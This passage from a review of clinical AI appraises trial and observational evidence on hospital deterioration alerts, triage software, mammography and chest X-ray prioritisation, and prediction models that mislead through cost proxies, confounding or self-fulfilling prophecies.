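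The study tested the model as part of a wider programme. RWJBarnabas Health also trained its clinicians, refined the alerts at one hospital before extending them to the others, and monitored how the alerts performed. According to the study, training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic calls to the response team probably produced the benefit together. A hospital that switched on the same score without these measures would have little reason to expect the same result.

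Staff acted on the alerts. The share of high-risk stays in which someone called the rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. In its statement, the group gives no figures for extra tests or antibiotics and does not report whether other patients waited longer while the team answered the additional calls.

### What the response team contributes

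Rapid response teams may reduce deaths without any prediction model. *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team* reports that deaths at one hospital fell from 15.5 to 13.7 per 1,000 discharges after the team was introduced. This was also a before-and-after comparison, but it makes it harder to attribute a fall in deaths to a model when a hospital strengthens its emergency response at the same time.

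Getting an ordinary warning score to the team faster may also help. *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)* (Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues, 2022) reports on a hospital in Riyadh where nurses had recorded vital signs, calculated a score by hand and then called the team. The hospital replaced this with a wireless network that sent the measurements and scores to the team automatically. Resuscitations fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 inpatient days, but here too, the periods before and after the change may have differed in other ways.

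A hospital would have to compare a predictive model with a simpler score, with the same team responding to both, to find out what the model adds. Products such as Epic's sepsis model often replace older rule-based alerts, but Yin and colleagues found no randomised trial that directly compared the two types of alert. Hospitals therefore have little evidence that paying for a more complex model will save more lives than improving the response to the alerts they already have.

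### Better comparisons without randomisation

Regression discontinuity studies can avoid some of the problems of before-and-after studies by comparing patients just above and just below an alert threshold. If the threshold is 60, patients who score 59 and 61 are almost equally ill, but only those who score 61 trigger an alert. A sudden difference in outcomes at 60 is therefore probably due to the alert and the response to it.

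*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) studied the Deterioration Index among 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. An alert prompted nurses and doctors to follow a shared procedure. The intervention lowered the combined risk of a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac or respiratory arrest by 10.4 percentage points.

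This is a large effect, but it is hard to interpret because the combined outcome includes calls to the response team. If the ward's own doctors come to the bedside after an alert, nurses have less reason to call the team, and the outcome improves even if the patient does not. This study counted those calls as a bad outcome, whereas in New Jersey more calls were part of how the system was supposed to work. This study's method also estimates the effect only for patients near the threshold, who may benefit more or less than the sickest ones.

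Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, introduced its Advance Alert Monitor in stages at 21 hospitals in Northern California. This let researchers compare hospitals with and without the system over the same months. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that mortality was 16% lower among 15,487 patients who reached the alert threshold than among 28,462 who would have triggered an alert if the system had been active. However, the first hospitals to adopt the system may also have been the best prepared to use it, which could explain part of the difference.

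Kaiser's alerts went to a central team of specially trained nurses, who reviewed the patient's record and contacted the hospital's response team. The nurses could therefore stop some false alarms before they reached the ward. The 16% figure applies to the model and these nurses together, so it may not hold for a hospital that sends every alert straight to a busy ward.

At Mount Sinai in New York, researchers sent alerts to staff on some units and suppressed them on others. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports that patients on the units with alerts were more likely to get drugs that support the heart and circulation and less likely to die within 30 days. Comparing units over the same period avoids confusing the effect of the alerts with changes over time, but the units may differ in their patients and staff.

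### The CONCERN trial

CONCERN is a warning system based on how closely nurses watch their patients. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on them more often and write more notes, sometimes before the patient's vital signs change much. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the model turns these patterns into an hourly risk score for the whole care team.

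The first Epic sepsis model performed badly partly because it followed clinicians' suspicions. CONCERN is designed to follow them. The nurse already suspects that something is wrong, but the doctor who can order treatment may not know. An alert can therefore be useful even after someone has noticed the problem, as long as it reaches a person who can act on it.

Researchers tested CONCERN in a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigned hospital units to receive the system or not. The results were first published in April 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*. The trial covered 60,893 hospital encounters on 74 units in two health systems. With CONCERN, the risk of death was 35.6% lower, the risk of sepsis 7.5% lower and the length of stay 11.2% shorter.

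The researchers later corrected the result for length of stay to about 4%, according to Yin and colleagues. The 35.6% figure for deaths is a reduction in the instantaneous risk of death, which is the rate at which patients still in hospital die at any given moment, not in the number of patients who died.

More patients on the CONCERN units had unexpected transfers to intensive care. Yin and colleagues note that extra transfers can mean staff recognised deterioration earlier, and the lower risk of death fits that reading. But the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed unexpected transfers among the outcomes the system was meant to reduce. It did not list extra antibiotics or tests as outcomes.

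### The SCREEN trial

In the SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia, Arabi and colleagues tested a much simpler alert. The software flagged any patient who had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and a change in mental state. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the alert went to the patient's nurse and doctor, who had been trained to respond and were expected to acknowledge it. The trial therefore tested the alert in combination with training and a set response.

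The trial used a stepped-wedge design. The software first ran silently on every ward, and groups of wards then switched to live alerts in random order. The figures below cover 60,055 admissions to wards at five hospitals between 2019 and 2021. They come from an appraisal by Critical Care Reviews, a website that assesses trials in intensive care.

| Outcome | Silent alerts | Live alerts | Difference after adjustment |
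|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.1% | 3.2% | 15% lower risk |
| Admission to intensive care | 5.1% | 6.0% | No clear difference |
| Emergency call for a suspected cardiac arrest | 0.6% | 1.0% | 24% higher odds |
| Start of dialysis or similar treatment | 3.6% | 4.5% | 20% higher odds |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.5% | 0.6% | 30% higher odds |
| New drug-resistant bacteria | 2.0% | 1.8% | 12% lower odds |

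The raw death rates were almost the same in the live and silent groups, and the benefit appeared only after adjustment. Adjusting was reasonable because more wards had live alerts later in the trial, during the covid-19 pandemic, and 11.8% of patients in the live group had covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the silent group. Similar death rates among sicker patients could well mean that the alerts saved lives. But the estimated benefit is only about five fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions, so a modest error in adjusting for the pandemic could create or hide it.

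The changes in treatment also seem small for such a large effect. Among patients with an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when the alert was live, compared with 6.8% when it was silent. That is roughly 330 extra patients given early fluids, and about 370 extra patients received new antibiotics at some point in their stay. The adjusted result implies about 140 deaths avoided, or one for every two or three extra patients given early fluids, with a similar ratio for antibiotics. Few treatments are that effective, so the alerts probably improved care in ways these measures missed, such as closer observation, or the adjusted estimate is too high.

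SCREEN is unusually informative about possible harms. Antibiotics make *C. difficile*, a gut infection, more likely, so an increase is plausible when more patients receive them. The adjusted results also imply about seven more patients per 1,000 admissions starting dialysis or similar treatment, more than the estimated number of deaths avoided. Some of these patients may have needed dialysis because they survived, but the trial cannot establish that. If the pandemic distorted the estimate for deaths, it may have distorted the dialysis estimate too.

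### The trials taken together

Yin and colleagues combined six trials, with 13,716 observations, to estimate how three kinds of system affect deaths on ordinary wards. An odds ratio below 1 indicates lower odds of death with the system than with standard care. The ranges show the values reasonably compatible with the data.

| System | Odds ratio for death | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based alerts | 0.91 | 0.35–2.30 |
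| Predictive models | 1.22 | 0.61–2.31 |
| Continuous monitoring with sensors | 0.70 | 0.36–1.29 |

All three ranges include both a large benefit and serious harm. Yin and colleagues rate their confidence in these estimates as very low and warn against concluding that the systems don't work. The result for transfers to intensive care was equally unclear.

The main analysis also left out the two large trials with the most encouraging results. SCREEN counted deaths over 90 days instead of 30, and CONCERN included intensive care units and reported a different measure of risk. When Yin and colleagues added SCREEN, the odds ratio for rule-based alerts became 0.86, with a narrower range of 0.53 to 1.41. This result suggests that the alerts may help, but it still does not establish that they do.

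Bias may have made predictive models look worse than they are. In the CoMET trial, some beds had a display showing the patient's predicted risk and others did not. Clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker into the beds with displays, which partly undid the randomisation. If the analysis did not fully correct for this, the displays would appear to have caused deaths that were due to the patients' illnesses.

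An earlier meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care for the management*, was more positive, concluding that automated sepsis alerts reduce mortality and that those based on machine learning appear to work better than those based on rules. Yin and colleagues instead found an apparent advantage for rule-based systems, but it disappeared once they grouped similar systems and used results that accounted for each trial's design. Conclusions about which type works better therefore seem to depend heavily on which studies researchers combine.

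*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a stepped-wedge randomised trial at several South Korean hospitals. The team, which includes employees of the medical AI company VUNO, has not yet published results.

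## How software puts patients in order

When software moves one patient up a queue, every patient they overtake waits longer. An alert may also take staff away from other patients, but a ranking always delays someone. Whether a ranking does more good than harm depends on who waits longer as well as who is seen sooner.

### Who gains time and who loses it

Suppose one radiologist reads a hospital's head scans. Ten arrive per hour on average, at random moments, and each takes her 4.8 minutes on average, though some take much longer than others. (Formally, the gaps between arrivals and the reading times both follow exponential distributions.) She is busy for 48 minutes of each hour, or 80% of the time. If she reads the scans in order of arrival, the average wait before she starts on one is:

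wait = 0.8 × 4.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 19.2 minutes

Now software flags some of the scans, and she reads every flagged scan before any unflagged one. She still finishes the scan she is reading, which costs a new arrival 0.8 × 4.8 = 3.84 minutes on average. A flagged scan then waits only for other flagged scans that came earlier. An unflagged scan waits for everything ahead of it and also for flagged scans that arrive later. If *f* is the share of scans that the software flags, the average waits are:

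flagged wait = 3.84 / (1 − 0.8*f*)

unflagged wait = 3.84 / ((1 − 0.8*f*) × (1 − 0.8))

| Share flagged | Wait if flagged | Wait if unflagged | Average of all scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.2 minutes | 19.2 minutes |
| 10% | 4.2 minutes | 20.9 minutes | 19.2 minutes |
| 40% | 5.6 minutes | 28.2 minutes | 19.2 minutes |

Prioritising scans does not change the average wait across all of them. When the software flags 10% of scans, each flagged scan is read 15 minutes sooner and each unflagged scan 1.7 minutes later. There are nine unflagged scans for every flagged one, so the gains and losses cancel out. The average could fall only if the flagged scans were also quicker to read.

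Suppose 5 of every 100 scans show a bleed and the software catches 90% of them. If it flags 10 of every 100 scans, about half of the flags are false alarms. If it flags 40, nearly nine in ten are. The extra false alarms delay a correctly flagged patient by about a minute and a half, but they delay a patient whose bleed the software missed by more than seven minutes, because that patient is now behind all of them. With 40% of scans flagged, the missed patient waits nine minutes longer than they would without the software.

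Even so, patients with bleeds wait less on average in both cases, about 6 minutes and 8 minutes. In this model, their average wait falls whenever the software's sensitivity is higher than the share of all scans it flags. Flagging scans at random would give a sensitivity equal to that share, so the software only has to do better than chance. A developer can therefore truthfully report a shorter average wait for urgent patients even though those the software misses wait longer than before.

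The effect also depends heavily on how busy the radiologist is. With five scans an hour, the ordinary wait is 3.2 minutes, and flagging 10% of scans saves each flagged patient about one minute. With 12 scans an hour, the ordinary wait is 115 minutes. Flagged patients then wait 5 minutes and unflagged patients 127, so a patient whose case the software misses waits 12 minutes longer than usual. Flagging therefore saves the most time in the same departments where it most delays missed cases.

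*Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) applies the same kind of model to software that flags medical images, and adds a class for emergencies that interrupt the radiologist. Departments often run several such tools at once. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) simulates this and warns about urgent conditions that none of the tools is designed to detect, such as subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Patients with these conditions wait behind everyone whom any tool flags, and a study that measures waits only for the conditions each tool targets will miss the delay.

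### Under-triage and over-triage in emergency departments

A missed case in an emergency department is usually a patient who was under-triaged, or given a lower priority than their condition warranted. Over-triage is the opposite error. Nurses made both errors long before software was involved. Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

*AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes a Kaiser Permanente audit of 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments. The audit compared the urgency level assigned to each patient with the care the patient turned out to need. The level was too high in 28.9% of visits and too low in 3.3%, or about 176,000 visits. About a third of the patients who needed a life-saving intervention were not assigned the most urgent level on arrival. Black patients were 19% more likely than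 White patients to be assigned too low a level, and patients who had recently been in intensive care were 37% more likely than other patients.

The audit assessed nurses' decisions in hindsight, so some of these errors were probably unavoidable. But a recent stay in intensive care is already in the patient's record, and software can check for it in a second. This is one of the clearer reasons to think a triage tool could help.

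Yesil (2026), in *AI Triage Catches Deterioration But Triggers False Alarms*, summarises a review of 27 studies of digital triage. According to its modelling, software would prevent 12 to 38 missed cases of critical illness per 10,000 visits and give 45 to 120 more patients too high a priority. That is three or four false alarms for each missed case avoided, far fewer than the 18 in the sepsis example from Mass General Brigham. These false alarms would make up about 1% of visits at most, too few to lengthen the queue much, though each could occupy a resuscitation bay that someone else needs.

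The models that calculate those figures varied greatly in accuracy between studies. Souza, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage*, found 19 publications on the subject. Fourteen were cross-sectional or retrospective studies, and none was a randomised trial. They conclude that many of the tools are not yet reliable enough for large-scale use, partly because few researchers have tested them on patients from other hospitals.

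### How TriageGO suggests a level

TriageGO, developed at Johns Hopkins University, is one of the few triage tools with published results from everyday use. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

A hypothetical 58-year-old woman arrives with pain in her abdomen. The nurse records her main complaint and measures her heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood pressure and oxygen level. The software adds her age, sex, current medical problems and whether she came by ambulance. Models trained on data from that particular emergency department then estimate the probability of three outcomes:

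- **Critical care:** she dies in hospital or goes to intensive care.
- **Emergency surgery:** she has an operation within 12 hours of the decision to admit her or send her home.
- **Admission:** she stays in hospital.

If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery reaches a set threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the probability of admission determines whether it recommends level 3, 4 or 5. For example, if the woman's risks of critical care and surgery are both below their thresholds but she has a 45% chance of admission, the software might recommend level 3. Within seconds, the nurse sees the level and a short written explanation of what raised or lowered the woman's risk. The nurse makes the final decision and can choose a different level.

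#### Results at three hospitals

Three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven health system adopted TriageGO between May 2021 and April 2023. Levin's team compared the 180 days before and after its introduction.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median length of visit | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |
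| Visits | 81,464 | 89,259 |

The main change was that nurses moved patients out of level 3, the middle level. Level 3 patients often wait longest, because more urgent patients go first and less urgent ones go to a separate fast-track area for minor problems. A patient who moves from level 3 to level 4 may therefore be seen sooner. If the move is a mistake, being sent to an area where staff expect minor problems is a greater danger to her than waiting too long.

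Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the software, after adjusting for other differences. They also say the shorter visits made room for the 9.6% rise in patient numbers. That seems to overstate the effect, because visits that are 5% shorter free up space for only about 5% more patients. Roughly half of the increase must have another explanation, such as spare capacity or people returning to hospitals as the covid-19 pandemic eased.

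Length of visit is also a weak measure of safety. The number of patients at levels 1 and 2 stayed at about 22,700 in each period, although the departments saw thousands more people. That could mean nurses had stopped over-triaging some patients or started under-triaging others. The paper is an economic analysis, and its evidence is about speed and capacity. An earlier report on the same departments covers patients' outcomes.

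A hospital might still want the tool for economic reasons. Revenue rose by $15.4 million. Operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most of a department's costs are fixed, but by only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same to provide.

#### Who carried out the studies

Some of the people who measured TriageGO's benefits also profit from it. Radiometer, a subsidiary of the medical technology company Danaher, sells the tool. Danaher funded the economic study, and Levin and his co-author Jeremiah Hinson work for another of its subsidiaries and are entitled to royalties. The results are not necessarily wrong, but the researchers had to make many choices, such as which other differences to adjust for, and Danaher stands to gain if those choices favour the tool.

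The same caution applies to the claim that the tool makes triage fairer. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to reduce inequity, and three of the paper's seven authors list Beckman Coulter, also a Danaher company, as an affiliation. The tool might plausibly help because race is not among the inputs that Levin's team lists, so a Black patient and a White patient with the same recorded data should get the same recommendation. However, if a nurse takes one patient's pain less seriously and records a milder complaint, the software receives the milder complaint. An independent team would need to compare under-triage between groups before and after the tool's introduction to settle the matter.

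### The Istanbul trial

A study from a busy state hospital in Istanbul reports much larger benefits than TriageGO's (Boğa, 2026, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*). Nurses triaged 18,000 patients, with 6,000 assigned at random to each of three methods: the AI tool Infermedica, the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester Triage System, which uses flowcharts. The average wait for a doctor was 15 minutes with Infermedica, 25 with the Severity Index and 35 with Manchester. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with Manchester.

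There are good reasons not to believe this claim, which implies that changing the triage method would save more lives than almost any treatment in the department.

The paper shows deaths only as percentages in a chart, but its statistics allow a rough estimate of the number. The uncertainty around an odds ratio depends mainly on the number of deaths in each group, *a* and *b*. For a ratio of 0.39 with a range of 0.32 to 0.47, 1/*a* + 1/*b* is about 0.0096. Since *a* is about 0.4 times *b*, this gives roughly 150 deaths with Infermedica and 370 with Manchester. The same method gives about 40 legal complaints in the Infermedica group, but the paper reports 50, so the method is more likely to underestimate the deaths than to overestimate them.

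This would mean about 6% of the Manchester patients died before leaving the emergency department, even though the study excluded anyone who had unstable vital signs or needed immediate life-saving treatment. In the SCREEN trial, by comparison, about 3% of patients ill enough to be admitted to a ward died in hospital within 90 days. If the Istanbul figures are right, more than 30 patients who had seemed stable died each day across all three groups, and the study covered only about a quarter of the department's visits.

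The groups also do not appear to have been randomly assigned. The study classified patients' risk from their vital signs and symptoms, using the same definitions for every triage method. Yet 20% of the Manchester patients fell into the highest-risk category, compared with 10% of the Infermedica patients. With 6,000 patients in each group, random assignment would almost never produce such a gap. Either the Manchester patients were sicker from the start, which could explain the extra deaths, or the triage method influenced the risk rating. The definition of the highest-risk category also includes people with severely abnormal vital signs, although the study reported excluding them.

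Several other figures are hard to reconcile with ordinary hospital data:

- Satisfaction scores averaged exactly 9, 8 and 7 out of 10. No Infermedica patient gave a score below 8, and no Manchester patient gave one above 8. The spread of scores in each group is what would result if a third of patients had given each of three neighbouring scores.
- The satisfaction table counts 18,000 patients, but only 12,800 answered the survey.
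- Two doctors checked 900 patients' records for triage errors, but the table reports errors as counts out of 18,000.
- The age groups add up to 17,746 patients, not 18,000.

In June 2025, seven months after data collection ended, an ethics committee approved the study as an analysis of routine data with no intervention beyond standard care. But the hospital normally uses a three-colour scale, so all three methods departed from its routine. Boğa warns that the study cannot establish cause and effect and calls for trials at more hospitals. Some of the discrepancies may be reporting errors, but there are so many that the mortality result cannot count as evidence until others have examined the underlying records.

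### Mammograms: who gets a second reader

Software can also rank patients to decide how much attention each scan gets, rather than how soon it is read. In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could choose which mammograms need two readers. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

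*Augmentation or erosion* reports that an interim analysis of about 80,000 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. A later analysis found 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 5.0 without it, and radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

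Software that helps find more cancers could still be unsafe, because giving most women only one reader could let dangerous cancers through. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results for about 105,900 women.

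| | With software | Two readers, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were 12% fewer interval cancers with the software, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so. It therefore supports the claim that the software can save a great deal of work without causing many more missed cancers, but it does not show that the software reduces their number.

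The higher sensitivity may also lead to overdiagnosis. Radiologists using the software found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, and treating them would be inappropriate. The European panel considers overdiagnosis unlikely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but small cancers that have not spread are also the kind most likely to be harmless. Only longer follow-up can show how many of the extra cancers would have caused harm.

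A hospital that copies this design also has to watch for software updates. In Norwegian data, version 1.7 of the software, which MASAI used, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. With version 1.7, about one in eight of those cancers scored below 10 and would have had only one reader.

MASAI also differs from the queue of head scans because the software reduced the total amount of reading. In the invented queue, cutting the average reading time by a fifth would reduce everyone's wait from 19.2 minutes to 6.8, and cases the software missed would benefit as much as any other. No reordering could shorten the wait for everyone.

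### Chest X-rays: a faster report but no faster diagnosis

The LungIMPACT trial, at five English hospital trusts, tested using software only to change the order in which chest X-rays were read. The software, qXR from Qure.ai, examined X-rays requested by family doctors and moved suspicious ones up for immediate reading. According to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, the researchers randomised weekdays, rather than patients, to the software or to routine care.

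*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the trial, which covered 93,326 X-rays and 558 patients with lung cancer. UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer* summarises them.

| Median time | With software | Routine care |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray to radiologist's report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
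| X-ray to urgent CT scan | 6 days | 7 days |
| X-ray to any CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| X-ray to cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

Only the report came significantly faster, and the study design may explain part of that gain. Reports took longer than a day, so X-rays from software days and routine days were probably waiting in the same list. A flagged X-ray from a software day could then be reported before an older one from a routine day, which would make the software days look faster and the routine days slower.

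The larger problem is that the software reordered only one of the several queues in which a patient with suspected lung cancer waits. It saved 13 hours, about 1% of the 46 days to diagnosis. After the X-ray report, the patient still waits for a CT scan, a clinic appointment and a meeting of specialists. The NHS standard is a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 scans in the trial met it. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the researchers advise against using software to reorder the X-ray list in this setting. They want a suspicious X-ray to trigger the next steps automatically, before the patient leaves the department.

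Delays were longest for patients whose cancers were missed at the first reading. The median time to diagnosis was 38 days when both the software and the radiologist classed the X-ray as abnormal, and 177 days when both classed it as normal. The software probably did not cause the longer delay, since the radiologist saw nothing abnormal either and about one in five lung cancers does not show up on an X-ray.

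In another 53 patients with cancer, the software flagged the X-ray but the radiologist's report did not mention an abnormality. These patients waited a median of 106 days. A second look at the X-ray might have helped them far more than an earlier first look. But the software's results differed from the radiologists' reports on about 28,000 X-rays (30% of the total), so a hospital would have to review hundreds of X-rays for each cancer it found this way.

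### When the software predicts the wrong thing

A ranking can be accurate and still put the wrong people first if what it predicts differs from what patients need. The best-known example is a commercial risk score that US hospitals used to select patients with complex illnesses for extra help, such as more nursing support and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

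The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost is already in the billing records and seems a reasonable substitute because sick people need more care, but it measures the care people receive, which may be less than they need. Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes and heart failure. One sees her specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other cannot get time off work for appointments and costs $7,000. The software ranks the first woman higher, although the second may need the extra help more.

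In the study, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The software did not use race as an input, but its scores reflected this difference in spending. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Selecting patients by illness instead would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from about 18% to 47%.

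The usual accuracy checks would have missed this disparity, because the software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. The error was choosing to predict costs. Obermeyer's team worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the disparity by 84%.

Triage tools carry a similar risk. TriageGO's lower levels depend on the probability of admission, and doctors sometimes admit patients because they live alone or have nobody to take them home, so the tool may overrate how urgent such patients are. Underrating urgency is more dangerous. If past patients with severe allergic reactions got adrenaline quickly and went home the same day, a model may learn that such reactions are not urgent. The main protection is a nurse who recognises the reaction.

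In response to the 2019 study, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the software, to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it. In 2024, the US health department issued a rule against discrimination through decision-support tools. It required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs. The cost-based score did not use race, so a search for tools that do would have missed it. To find the problem, a hospital would have had to compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score.

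## Treatment recommendations learned from past patients

Software that recommends a treatment needs to estimate how a patient would do with and without it, but each patient's record shows only one of those outcomes. If the doctor gives the man with pneumonia a steroid and he recovers, nobody can find out whether he would have recovered without it.

Risk scores avoid this problem by predicting what will happen to patients under usual care, but that prediction isn't enough to choose a treatment. Suppose a drug would lower an 80-year-old woman's risk of dying from 40% to 38%, and a 50-year-old man's from 15% to 5%. A risk score would rank the woman first, even though the drug would lower the man's risk by five times as many percentage points.

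### Estimating a treatment effect

The treatment effect is the difference between a patient's expected outcomes with and without the treatment. For a drug that is meant to prevent deaths:

treatment effect = risk of death with the drug − risk of death without it

The effect is −10 percentage points for the man and −2 for the woman. Since each patient either gets the drug or doesn't, software has to estimate the effect by comparing different people. The comparison goes wrong if doctors choose treatments for reasons that also affect the outcome, a problem called confounding. In this invented example, doctors give a drug mostly to the sickest patients:

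| | Got the drug | Did not get the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 120 of 400 died (30%) | 40 of 100 died (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 5 of 100 died (5%) | 40 of 400 died (10%) |
| All patients | 125 of 500 died (25%) | 80 of 500 died (16%) |

The drug lowers the risk of death in both groups, but overall the patients who got it died more often. Software that compared only the bottom row would recommend against a drug that saves lives. Comparing patients of similar severity gives the right answer, as long as the hospital recorded how ill they were.

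An estimate from records therefore depends on the records containing everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Researchers cannot confirm this from the data. If a doctor withholds a drug because a patient looks frail, and nobody records the frailty, the software cannot adjust for it.

Every kind of patient must also have had some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it. If doctors had given the drug to all 500 severely ill patients, there would be no untreated patients like them for comparison. The treatment in the records must be the same as the one future patients will receive, and one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome. Assigning intensive care beds breaks that last condition, because giving a bed to one patient may deny it to another.

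In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so unrecorded differences such as frailty tend to balance out between the groups.

### How asthma came to look protective

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), one of the models learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

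Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, but this was because doctors considered asthma a serious danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. Suppose, using invented figures, that 8% of patients with asthma die with intensive care, 25% would die if sent home, and 11% of other patients die. A model trained on the records would give the asthma patients a risk of 8% and class them as safe to send home. For every 100 patients sent home as a result, 17 more would die than with intensive care.

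Testing the model on other patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the error, because any of them who had asthma also went to intensive care. The prediction was accurate as long as nobody used it to change the treatment of patients with asthma.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers rejected them because, although they could have corrected the asthma error, they could not see what else the networks had learned. For example, the networks might also have rated pregnant women as low-risk because doctors had treated them aggressively. The team chose logistic regression because its weights are easy to read and they could change the one for asthma.

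Caruana and colleagues later showed that a readable model need not be less accurate. They used data on 14,199 patients with pneumonia, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died. Their model adds up a separate curve for each factor, such as age or heart rate, plus a few terms for pairs of factors. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly above logistic regression's 0.843. It too had learned to treat asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

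A readable model lets people find such errors, but someone still has to recognise them. The asthma term stood out because it lowered the predicted risk when it should have raised it. If intensive care had removed only half of the extra risk, asthma would have looked mildly dangerous, and probably nobody would have questioned it.

Correcting the error is harder than finding it. Setting the weight for asthma to zero treats patients with asthma as average, which still understates their risk. Choosing a higher weight requires medical judgement, because the records contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive care. Adding intensive care to the model as a factor might not be enough either. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project, suggests that people with asthma also notice breathing trouble sooner and get to a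 doctor faster, and hospital records rarely include how long patients took to see a doctor.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

A hospital that had acted on the asthma prediction would at least have seen the model fail, as patients classed as low-risk began to die. But some harmful models look just as accurate, or even more accurate, after a hospital starts using them. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) explain in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that this can happen when clinicians withhold treatment from patients who are expected to do badly.

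In one example, a hospital offers radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital limits it to patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts shorter survival for them and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

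Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour and that radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing ones:

| Alive after six months | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths. The model gives only two scores, a high chance of survival for slow-growing tumours and a low one for fast-growing tumours, so the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity here is the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours, and specificity is the share of non-survivors who had fast-growing ones.

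- Before: sensitivity = 80/120 = 67%, specificity = 60/80 = 75%, AUROC = 0.71
- After: sensitivity = 80/100 = 80%, specificity = 80/100 = 80%, AUROC = 0.80

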